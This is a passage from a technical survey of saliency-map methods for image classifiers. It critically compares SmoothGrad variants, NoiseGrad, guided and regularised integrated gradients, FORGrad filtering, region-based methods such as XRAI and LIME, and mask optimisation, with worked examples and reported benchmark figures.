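The usual noise is also large. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 10% is ten times the perturbation Smilkov and colleagues used to demonstrate the fluctuation. With $\sigma = 0.15$, hardly any noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour picture are close to the original, which the map is supposed to explain. The picture has 150,528 values, so nearly every copy lies at a Euclidean distance of about $0.15 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 58$ from it.

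In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that noise of 10% to 20% was enough to push pictures across the network's decision boundary and significantly lower its accuracy. They therefore suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by picking up gradients from the steep region near the boundary, as well as by averaging out the fluctuation.

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ is saturated at $x = 2$, so its raw gradient there is zero. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy samples fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives $x$ a score of about 0.16. This is an improvement over zero, but the score comes entirely from samples where the function is not saturated. Similarly, if the noisy copies of a photograph that contribute to its map are misclassified, the map partly describes how the network responds to images it classifies incorrectly.

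A reasonable way to set the noise level $\sigma$ is to check the class scores of the noisy copies and lower $\sigma$ if the predictions start to change. One can then add copies until the maps from two independent runs agree. Maps at half and double the chosen $\sigma$ will show readers how much the result depends on it.

### AdaptGrad and values outside the valid range

Gaussian noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel is at the edge of that range, so half of its noisy values are darker than black. Zhou and colleagues applied SmoothGrad with 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were out of range, with some in every photograph. They argue that the network's response to such values is meaningless and leaves a residue in the map that averaging more copies cannot remove.

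Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each value $x_i$ its own noise level according to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min\big(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\; |x_i - x_{\max}|\big)}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erfinv}\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}$$

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function and $c$ is a confidence level, which the paper sets to 0.95. The denominator is then about 2.24, and at most 2.5% of the noisy values can fall outside the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 gets noise of 0.22 and a dark value of 0.1 gets 0.045. Pure black and pure white get none, although the gradient at a black pixel still varies with the noise on the pixels around it. Because the noise depends on the picture, each map comes from its picture's own surrogate rather than from one smoothed function shared by all pictures.

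Zhou and colleagues evaluated AdaptGrad with four metrics. Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is and information level measures its entropy, so both describe how tidy the map is. Consistency tests whether the map is compatible with what the model has learned, and invariance tests whether it stays the same when a constant is added to all the data. Consistency and invariance are closer to measures of faithfulness, but a map can pass both without being faithful.

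| Metric | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness, VGG16 | 0.5421 | 0.5334 | 0.5608 |
| Sparseness, ResNet50 | 0.5626 | 0.5536 | 0.5659 |
| Consistency, small digit classifier | 0.0209 | 0.0189 | 0.0203 |
| Invariance, small digit classifier | 0.3483 | 0.3625 | 0.3480 |

AdaptGrad's maps were the sparsest of the three. On consistency and invariance, AdaptGrad nearly matched the raw gradient, which Zhou and colleagues count as a pass. They measured information level only for integrated gradients, where AdaptGrad did better than SmoothGrad in five of six comparisons. These results suggest that AdaptGrad makes tidier maps than SmoothGrad, but they don't show that it describes the network better than the raw gradient does.

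It also isn't clear that the out-of-range values cause the difference. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's average noise level would be about 11%, little more than half the 20% used for SmoothGrad in the comparison. The comparison has no control with SmoothGrad at 11%, so the benefit could come from adding less noise.

### Absolute values, squares and variances

The convolution identity holds only for an average of signed gradients. Some versions change the gradients before averaging them, and the result can be a very different map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, point out that Smilkov and colleagues defined two methods, one that averages signed gradients and one that averages their squares:

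$$M^{\mathrm{sq}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)^2$$

VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes it as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

$$M^{\mathrm{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)^2 - \hat{M}_c(x)^2$$

The squared map is therefore the VarGrad map plus the square of the SmoothGrad map. For the rippled function at $\sigma = 0.05$, with many samples, the signed average is 1, the average absolute value is about 6.4, the average square is 51 and the variance is 50. The signed average removes the ripple, but the other three values come almost entirely from it, so squaring the gradients measures the size of the meaningless fluctuation instead of suppressing it.

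A linear model gives the opposite result. For $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$, the squared map is $(9, 4, 0.25)$, which preserves the ranking by sensitivity. The VarGrad map is $(0, 0, 0)$, because the gradient is the same at every copy. Adebayo and colleagues cite the theoretical result that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. For a smooth function and little noise, its score for input $i$ is approximately

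$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

so it marks the inputs whose influence depends most on the values of other inputs. That can be useful to know, but a heat map of it should not carry the label "importance" without explanation.

### Noise on the weights

NoiseGrad leaves the picture alone and perturbs the network. Bykov and colleagues multiply every trained weight by a random number close to 1, compute a map with the altered network, and average over $m$ such networks:

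$$E_{\mathrm{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E\big(x, f(\cdot\,; W_i)\big), \qquad W_i = \hat{W}\cdot\eta_i, \quad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I)$$

$E$ can be any attribution method, and $\hat{W}$ is the trained weights. They recommend using ten altered networks and raising the noise until accuracy has fallen 5% of the way to chance. A classifier with 92% accuracy on ten equally common classes would fall to about 88%. This rule has an advantage over SmoothGrad's because it bases the noise level on the model's behaviour instead of the map's appearance. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image, at half the usual level for each.

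They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so that the background gave no information about the class. The share of top-ranked pixels that fell on the digit was 0.73 for the raw gradient, 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, and 0.84 for FusionGrad. NoiseGrad's maps were also much more stable than SmoothGrad's under small changes to the picture.

The gain in faithfulness was slight. Their measure correlates the scores of groups of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels. The correlation was 0.34 for the raw gradient, 0.35 for SmoothGrad, 0.36 for NoiseGrad and 0.37 for FusionGrad, each with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The smoothed maps were also less sparse than the raw ones, as SmoothGrad's were in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, so averaging can spread attribution out even when it makes a map look cleaner.

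A NoiseGrad map averages the attribution maps of slightly worse networks, made by randomly perturbing the trained network's weights. This takes far less compute than averaging over networks from separate training runs, because it requires no further training. But the perturbed networks are all variations on the same solution, so the map cannot show which features a network from another training run would have learned.

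### Quieter integration paths

Integrated gradients already average gradients along a line from the baseline to the image, but their maps are still noisy. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the noise to the path. In one example, the score barely changed after the first 30% of the line, but individual pixels still had large gradients. These gradients tended to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they added up instead of cancelling.

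Guided integrated gradients chooses a different path for each picture. At each step, the algorithm considers only the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, and moves the 10% of them with the smallest absolute gradients towards the picture. Pixels with large gradients move later, when their gradients may have dropped. The attributions still add up to the total change in the score, as they do for any path.

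However, how the total is divided among the inputs depends on the path. For $f = x_1x_2$, a straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives each input one half, while moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives the whole amount to $x_2$. The attributions add up to 1 in both cases. A path chosen to avoid large gradients will therefore produce a less noisy map almost by design. Myana and colleagues object that such a path may discard informative gradients along with the noise.

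A path that wanders far from the straight line may also pass through pictures unlike any that the network has seen. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, points on the straight line that the path has to pass through. They then measured how well the maps separated pixels that human annotators had marked from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Retina scans |
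|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Raw gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad with guided, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.645 |

SmoothGrad gave the biggest improvement on photographs, but on the retina scans it lowered integrated gradients' agreement with annotators from 0.833 to 0.637, about the level of an edge detector. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps suit this task better. The network detects signs of diabetic eye disease, which can be very small, and averaging over noisy copies may remove them from the map. The sample had only 165 scans, and agreement with annotators is not the same as faithfulness, but a drop this large is a good reason not to carry settings over from photographs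 to medical images.

They also ran a test without annotators, revealing the highlighted regions and tracking how quickly the model's score recovered. On Inception, integrated gradients scored 0.499, the guided version with 40 anchors 0.551 and Grad-CAM 0.739, so the better path gave a modest gain.

Myana and colleagues keep the straight line and change how each step divides its credit. As the path moves, the score changes by a small amount $df$ at each step. Their entropy-regularised method shares this amount among the pixels by the weights

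$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit is spread. Take three pixels with gradients 2, 1 and 0. At $\tau = 0.5$ the first pixel gets 99.7% of the credit. At $\tau = 3$, the recommended value, the shares are 61%, 23% and 16%, and at $\tau = 100$ they are almost equal.

The third pixel has no effect on the score in this example, yet the map assigns it 16% of the credit. Raw gradients and integrated gradients would assign it none. This is a serious defect if someone uses the map to check whether a model ignores a region, although the ranking of the pixels within each step is still correct.

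Myana and colleagues prove that the part of the instability caused by changing weights has an upper bound proportional to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Some of the method's stability is therefore guaranteed by construction, since the map becomes uniform as $\tau$ grows, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. In their experiments, the noise in the maps kept falling as the temperature rose, but fidelity and localisation peaked at a temperature of about 3 and then declined.

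At $\tau = 3$ the method was far more stable than the other methods and about as good as the best of them in tests that add or remove pixels. One of these, the insertion test, reveals pixels in order of their attribution scores and tracks the model's confidence. On ResNet101, the method scored 0.489 in this test, integrated gradients 0.395 and SmoothGrad 0.183. SmoothGrad came last in the insertion test on all six networks. The comparison did not include the raw gradient, so SmoothGrad's low scores may come from using gradients near the image rather than from smoothing them.

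### Certifying pixels by vote

Averaging can also guarantee a limit on how much a small change to the picture will alter the map. Levine and colleagues proved a first version of this guarantee for SmoothGrad. They set the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy's map to one and the rest to zero, then average the maps. If the averages of high-ranked and lower-ranked pixels are far enough apart, a minimum number of the top pixels must stay at the top under any sufficiently small change to the picture.

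Fifty copies are far too few for this. For a standard ImageNet image, with scores between 0 and 1, the margin of error that holds for all 150,528 values at once with 95% probability is 0.395. A pixel that averages 0.5 could have a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the margin to 0.031.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They compute a map for each of 100 noisy copies and mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels in each as important. Every copy then has one vote on every pixel. If the probability of one verdict exceeds a threshold $q$, with a statistical margin for the limited number of votes, they certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise they abstain. A certified verdict holds for every change to the picture whose overall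 size, measured as a Euclidean distance, is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $q = 0.75$, the radius is 0.10.

This radius is small. A change of this size, spread evenly over a picture with values from 0 to 1, would alter each value by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of the step between adjacent brightness levels on the usual 256-level scale. The guarantee applies to the map produced by the vote, not to the original map of the clean picture.

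Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers. They could certify almost no pixels for the raw gradient and integrated gradients, computed at the input. They certified far more for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, and for RISE, which masks random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores. Deleting the pixels certified as important for these two methods also caused the steepest drops in the model's confidence.

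The share of certified pixels can be misleading when $K$ is small. If a method assigned scores at random and $K$ were 5, each pixel would land in the bottom 95% in about 95 of the 100 copies, and the procedure would certify most of the picture as unimportant. The pixels certified as important are more informative, but they can also be wrong. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the raw gradient produced an almost constant grid. Its pixels had very high certification rates, but in composites of four photographs the grid identified the one containing the class no better than chance.

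## Filtering a map and grouping its pixels into regions

SmoothGrad combines gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, but doesn't mix the scores of neighbouring pixels. A filter instead blends each pixel's score with those around it in a single map, and grouping gives all the pixels in a region the same score.

### Blurring a map versus averaging over inputs

To blur a finished map $M$, software replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores nearby, where the weights $k$ shrink with distance:

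$$B_i(x) = \sum_j k(i-j)\,M_j(x)$$

Blurring a map is a convolution, as SmoothGrad is, so the two are easy to confuse. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that perturbing the input damps high frequencies and that taking the gradient amplifies them. Frequency there means how quickly the model's output varies as the input changes, whereas in a blur it means how quickly the scores vary from one pixel to the next.

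The linear model $S = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$ has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives $(3, -2, 0.5)$ at any noise level. Blurring that map with a weight of one half on each pixel and one quarter on each neighbour, repeating the end values at the edges, gives $(1.75, -0.125, -0.125)$, which makes $x_2$ look almost irrelevant.

The blurred scores still have an exact meaning. If $x_1$ brightens by 0.75 units and $x_2$ by 0.25, the class score rises by $2.25 - 0.5 = 1.75$. In general, with a symmetric blur, the blurred gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the class score changes as a soft spot of light centred there brightens. Blurring therefore changes the unit of explanation from a pixel to a spot, without changing the model. If the software takes absolute values first, the blurred score instead gives the effect of changing every pixel in the spot in whichever direction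 raises the class score.

### How pooling and strides put grids into gradients

A filter is most useful against speckle with a known cause. Muzellec and colleagues designed FORGrad, for example, to filter out the regular patterns that pooling and strided layers put into gradients.

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block, often two by two. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value. If a gradient of 8 arrives at every two-by-two block, each block ends up with one 8 and three zeros. Average pooling would give all four positions a gradient of 2.

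A filter with a stride of 2 moves two positions at a time. If it is three positions wide, every second position falls under two placements of the filter and the others fall under only one. Backpropagating even a uniform gradient through the filter therefore produces stripes.

Muzellec and colleagues replaced these operations in ResNet50 with average pooling and found much less fine-scale power in the gradient. In VGG16, max-pooling added less fine-scale power with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, and increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

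They call these patterns artifacts, but the derivatives are correct. A tiny change to one of the three smaller values in a block has no effect on the score. The pattern becomes misleading for larger changes, which can make a different value the largest.

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the fine detail carries information by using the gradient to predict the model's output on altered pictures, with the approximation $f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)$. Predictions from filtered gradients were almost as accurate as those from the full gradient, and much more accurate than those from zeros, random noise or a shuffled gradient. This result depends on the alterations, because fine detail in the gradient contributes nothing to the prediction when the change to the picture is smooth, even if the network relies heavily on fine detail elsewhere.

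### FORGrad and its cut-off

FORGrad filters each gradient before the attribution method uses it:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score for the picture, or for each noisy copy or path step if the method needs several.
2. Split it into waves with a Fourier transform.
3. Set every wave above a cut-off frequency to zero.
4. Transform back, and continue with the attribution method as usual.

The cut-off $k$ differs for each combination of network and method. Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet pictures, from 224, which means no filtering, down to almost nothing. They kept the value with the best average insertion score minus deletion score, which they call faithfulness:

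$$k^* = \arg\max_k\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Ins}(\varphi_k(x)) - \mathrm{Del}(\varphi_k(x))\big]$$

Here $\varphi_k(x)$ is the map made with cut-off $k$. In the paper's example for gradient times input, the best cut-off was 10, which turned the speckle into broad patches. At 5, the map was too diffuse to read.

They then measured the same score on 1,280 other pictures. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling:

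| Method, before → after filtering | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

SmoothGrad gained the most on ResNet50, which suggests that averaging over noisy copies had left much of the fine-scale pattern. Filtering the finished SmoothGrad map instead of the gradients raised its score only to 0.32. Averaging and filtering are both linear, so their order does not affect a signed average with a fixed cut-off. The gap must come from something else, such as taking absolute values between the two steps.

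### Tuning a filter to the score that judges it

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise this score, so a gain on it is unsurprising. The average could not fall on the tuning pictures, because leaving the maps unfiltered was one of the options. Testing on new pictures shows that the cut-off generalises, but the gain could still come from quirks of the insertion and deletion tests.

Results on other measures were mixed. Most maps became more stable under small changes to the input, but μFidelity, which correlates the scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, barely changed. For the raw gradient, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues discount this result because μFidelity seems to give speckled maps higher scores. Random scattered dots scored 0.31 on it and random smooth blobs 0.14, whereas both scored close to zero on insertion minus deletion.

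That control shows that a smooth blob in the wrong place doesn't improve the score. It doesn't show whether the smoother of two maps that highlight the same object scores better just because it is smooth. The size of the gain also depends on the details of the test. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced missing pixels with random noise, SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, although the raw gradient's stayed at about 0.1.

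An outside test in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reported smaller gains, with FORGrad raising integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407 and the raw gradient from 0.294 to 0.308. The paper labels these as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered figures match its averages over four networks, and its detailed results give the raw gradient 0.396 on ResNet50, not 0.294. It is therefore unclear how much FORGrad helped, or whether it helped on ResNet50 at all.

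Møller and colleagues also trained a second network to rank pixels, optimising it directly for insertion and deletion. It scored 0.607 on ResNet50, the best of all the methods they compared. Because direct optimisation works this well, the score is weak evidence for any method tuned on it.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) points out that FORGrad also applies one cut-off to every picture, and that its filter can only suppress high frequencies. If a network identifies most animals by their shape but one species by its fine markings, a cut-off chosen for the average picture may erase the markings from the map.

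### Blurring a finished map

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested the simpler treatment of applying a Gaussian blur to finished maps. They joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured what share of a map's positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Without blurring, positive scores from integrated gradients and input times gradient were almost as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it.

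On VGG11, blurring made both methods localise much better. With the widest blur, integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM, even though they trace the score all the way back to the pixels and Grad-CAM does not. The blurred maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids as Grad-CAM, as the rank correlations between their localisation scores show:

| Blur width (standard deviation) | None | 8 pixels | 32 pixels | 64 pixels |
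|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Input × gradient, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Input × gradient, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The improvement comes from positive and negative scores cancelling. Suppose the correct photograph has the scores $+3, -1, +3, -1$ and another has $+2, -3, +2, -3$. The correct one has 6 of the 10 units of positive attribution, or 60%. After averaging within each photograph, the scores are $+1$ and $-0.5$, so the correct one has all of the positive attribution.

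This works only if the signs are meaningful. In a network of ReLUs and linear layers, input times gradient adds up to the class score, apart from constants called biases, so a local sum gives the net contribution of an area. Batch normalisation recentres the values inside a network around zero. Rao and colleagues argue that this scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves information from them into the biases. Blurring input times gradient hardly helped on ResNet18, which uses batch normalisation, and it stopped helping on VGG11 when they added batch normalisation to that network.

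Blurring also spreads attribution to regions that had no influence. In a second test, Rao and colleagues disconnected the network so that only one photograph could affect the class score. The unblurred maps were almost perfect, because the gradient elsewhere was zero, but blurring leaked some attribution across the borders and slightly lowered the localisation score. Neither test can detect a loss of detail within a photograph, since both measure only which quarter of a 448-pixel-wide grid the attribution falls in.

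### Superpixels as the unit in LIME

Blurring smooths a map across object edges just as it does within uniform areas such as sky, but superpixels follow the visible edges. A superpixel is a small connected group of similar pixels.

LIME divides the picture into superpixels, makes many copies with random sets of them blanked out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model with one on-off variable per superpixel, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in this model. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) explains that the segmentation determines both the linear model's features and how the copies are altered. LIME therefore can't give separate scores to two things in the same superpixel, however many copies it makes.

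### Ranking regions with XRAI

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, pool pixel scores into regions instead of blanking them. They had noticed that integrated gradients can divide credit between pixels almost arbitrarily. For $f = x_1x_2$, the choice of integration path changes how credit is split between the two inputs but not the total, so a region containing both gets the same score for any path.

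Their algorithm has three stages:

1. Segment the picture six times, from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap. Drop segments smaller than 20 pixels, and widen the others by 5 pixels so that they include the edges of objects.
2. Compute integrated gradients from a black baseline and a white one, and combine them. Black pixels can then receive credit too.
3. Start with an empty selection $M$. Repeatedly add the segment $s$ whose new pixels have the highest average attribution $A_i$, until the selection covers the picture:

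$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i$$

The order of selection ranks the regions. (For their published results, they used a variant that averages over the whole selection, including the new segment.)

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared methods by restoring a blurred picture, highest-ranked areas first, and tracking how the model's confidence recovered. On ResNet50, XRAI scored 0.749, Grad-CAM 0.760, integrated gradients with the same two baselines 0.575, and a random ranking 0.445. On Inception, XRAI scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, with 0.720 against 0.703. XRAI was clearly better at matching human outlines of objects, scoring 0.836 against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients.

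They plotted confidence against the compressed file size of the restored picture instead of the number of restored pixels, arguing that a pixel count heavily penalises connected regions. But scattered pixels compress badly, so using file size puts grainy maps at a disadvantage. The comparison with Grad-CAM, which also produces connected areas, is therefore fairer than the one with integrated gradients. In the Grad-CAM comparison, the two methods were about equal.

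### Averaging gradients within superpixels

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each pixel's gradient with the average gradient over its superpixel. This average is exactly proportional to the derivative of the score as the whole superpixel brightens evenly. Similarly, a blurred gradient is exact for the brightening of a soft spot of light.

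They prove that this never increases the distance between the maps of two networks. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, for example, have entirely different gradients, but if the two pixels form one superpixel, both maps become $(1,1)$. The theorem guarantees stability, but it holds for any fixed grouping, even a random one or a single group covering the whole picture, so it doesn't show that the grouping preserves anything useful.

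The choice of groups therefore needs testing. On 200 ImageNet pictures, Gong and colleagues compared superpixels with the same number of squares and of random groups. These are their results for the raw gradient, in per cent:

| Measure | Pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
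| μFidelity (higher is better) | 27.9 | 27.2 | 26.8 | 24.1 |

Superpixels beat the other groupings on every measure, so following visible edges helps. Compared with single pixels, they substantially improved only the insertion score. The insertion test reveals pixels on a blank picture, so the gain may only reflect that the network recognises a coherent patch more easily than scattered dots. For integrated gradients, superpixels worsened the deletion score, raising it from 11.3 to 13.4.

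Gong and colleagues found that 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels worked well, or about 25 to 50 pixels each in a 224 by 224 image. Much larger superpixels worsened both stability and μFidelity. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that differences between networks matter less to someone debugging one model.

### Regions from segmentation models

Recent work often uses large pretrained vision models to define regions, since they outline whole objects better than colour-based superpixels do. *Beyond Pixels* uses these segments in LIME. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) clusters the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, into 16 to 128 regions, with random blocks and a regular grid as controls.

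The choice of regions can strongly affect insertion and deletion scores. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) scores regions by Shapley values, which average the change in the model's output when a region is added to every possible set of the others. On ImageNet, superpixels had an insertion score of 0.736 and a deletion score of 0.223, while regions from a simple brightness threshold had 0.553 and 0.406. The networks and scoring rule were the same, so the difference comes from the regions.

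Prabhakaran and colleagues' own method uses nested bright and dark shapes, extracted from the picture without a segmentation model. It scored 0.876 on insertion and 0.126 on deletion, better than either alternative. They warn that it may work less well for predictions based on fine texture.

Pooling can also hide differences between methods. *PhaseWin* (2026) converts the maps of pixel-based methods into region scores before comparing them with methods that rank regions directly. This makes the methods comparable, but two maps that highlight different pixels in the same regions will get the same result.

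### Cancellation and undeserved credit

Summing or averaging attributions over a region can hide pixels that affect the model's output, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose a model computes $S = 5x_1 - 5x_2$, and a region contains just these two pixels, both equal to 1, with attributions of $+5$ and $-5$. The region's sum and average are both zero, which matches the effect of setting both pixels to zero, since $S$ doesn't change. But the model responds strongly to the contrast between the pixels, and setting only the second to zero raises $S$ by 5. A region score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the pixels in the region.

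In one of Kapishnikov and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a balloon, areas with strong pixel scores disappear from the XRAI map because their scores add up to nearly zero. The researchers consider this a benefit because those scores may be noise, but the region's total alone is not enough to tell noise from a real contrast.

Adding up absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives the two pixels a score of 10. But a background region of 100 pixels with meaningless scores of $\pm 0.2$ would then get 20. Reporting both totals is safer. If a region has a net score near zero but a large absolute total, its pixels should be examined more closely.

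Averaging scores over a region can also assign credit to pixels that the model doesn't use. For example, a 100-pixel region might cover a whole bird when the classifier uses only the 10 pixels of the beak. If each beak pixel scores 5 and the other 90 pixels score zero, the region averages 0.5. The map then highlights the whole bird, although 90% of that area had no effect on the output.

Averaging can also rank background above the object. A patch of 10 background pixels that score 1 each averages 1, so it ranks above the bird, although its total is 10 and the bird's is 50. Ranking by total instead favours large regions. For example, 1,000 pixels of sky at 0.06 each total 60, which is more than the bird's total. XRAI's overlapping segments reduce the problem if the segmentation produces a separate segment for the beak, because that segment would rank first.

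A test that removes whole regions will not reveal this error. Deleting the bird also deletes the beak, so the model's confidence falls just as it would if every part of the bird mattered. Removing the region's parts separately would reveal the error.

### When a region is the right unit

Grouping pixels into regions makes sense when the question is about the regions themselves. For example, removing the whole animal or the whole background tests which of them a classifier relies on. Grouping also makes sense when neighbouring pixels are nearly interchangeable, because the path or the training seed may change how credit is divided among them without changing their total.

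Some classifiers use regions in their computation. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes one that receives an image as a set of segments from existing segmentation models and adds up the evidence from each. The classifier therefore computes each segment's contribution to the class score directly, although the map still doesn't show which part of the segment produced that contribution.

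For most networks, the segmentation is independent of the classifier. A boundary around a dog reflects the picture's colours or what a segmentation model has learned to group as an object, but the classifier may respond to a texture, a watermark that crosses several regions, or the shadow beside the dog. The outlines would look just as convincing for a network with random weights, so only the regions' scores and their order can carry information about the classifier.

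The network's architecture matters too. In Møller and colleagues' comparison, RISE, whose random masks produce broad, smooth maps, beat integrated gradients on two older convolutional networks but lost on ConvNeXt and ViT:

| Insertion minus deletion | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |

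They suggest that a bias towards connected areas suits the older networks but may hamper explanations of networks that process images in patches. A preference for regions that holds for ResNet50 may therefore not hold for a transformer.

How coarse the regions can be also depends on the reader's task. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to show designers which parts of an app screen made a button look tappable. It warns that summarising by region may leave out important details, and that the heat maps take practice to read. When a few pixels can decide the outcome, as in finding early signs of disease in a scan, the pixel map should appear beside the region map.

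Anyone using regions can check how much the result depends on the segmentation by repeating the analysis with a different segmentation algorithm and with a plain grid that has as many squares as there were regions. If the same part of the picture ranks highest each time, the finding does not depend on where the boundaries fall. If a different part ranks highest, the next step is to split the disputed regions and test their parts.

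## Optimising a mask under smoothness and sparsity penalties

Filtering and pooling tidy a map after another method has scored the pixels. Mask methods instead search for the smallest region that preserves the model's prediction, or whose removal destroys it. The result is easy to check by applying the mask to the image and measuring the model's new score. But the search needs penalties that favour smooth, compact shapes, and these penalties help determine which region it finds.

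### The objective, term by term

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up the search that many later mask methods build on. Their mask $m$ gives each location $u$ a number from 0 (delete that part of the image) to 1 (leave it unchanged). They delete a region by replacing it with a constant colour, random noise or a heavily blurred copy of itself. They mostly use blur, because constant colours and noise make it easier for the search to create sharp, artificial contrasts.

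In the deletion version, the search minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);\,m)\big)\Big]$$

- $f_c(\Phi(x;m))$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ once the mask has altered the picture. A good deletion mask makes it small.
- $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ is the mask size, the total amount of deletion over all locations. Without this term, the search could simply delete the whole picture.
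- $\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$ is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each raised to the power $\beta$. It favours smooth, connected regions.
- $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is an average over small random shifts $\tau$ between picture and mask. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with particular pixels does badly on this average.

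The preservation version reverses the roles, looking for the smallest region that keeps the probability high.

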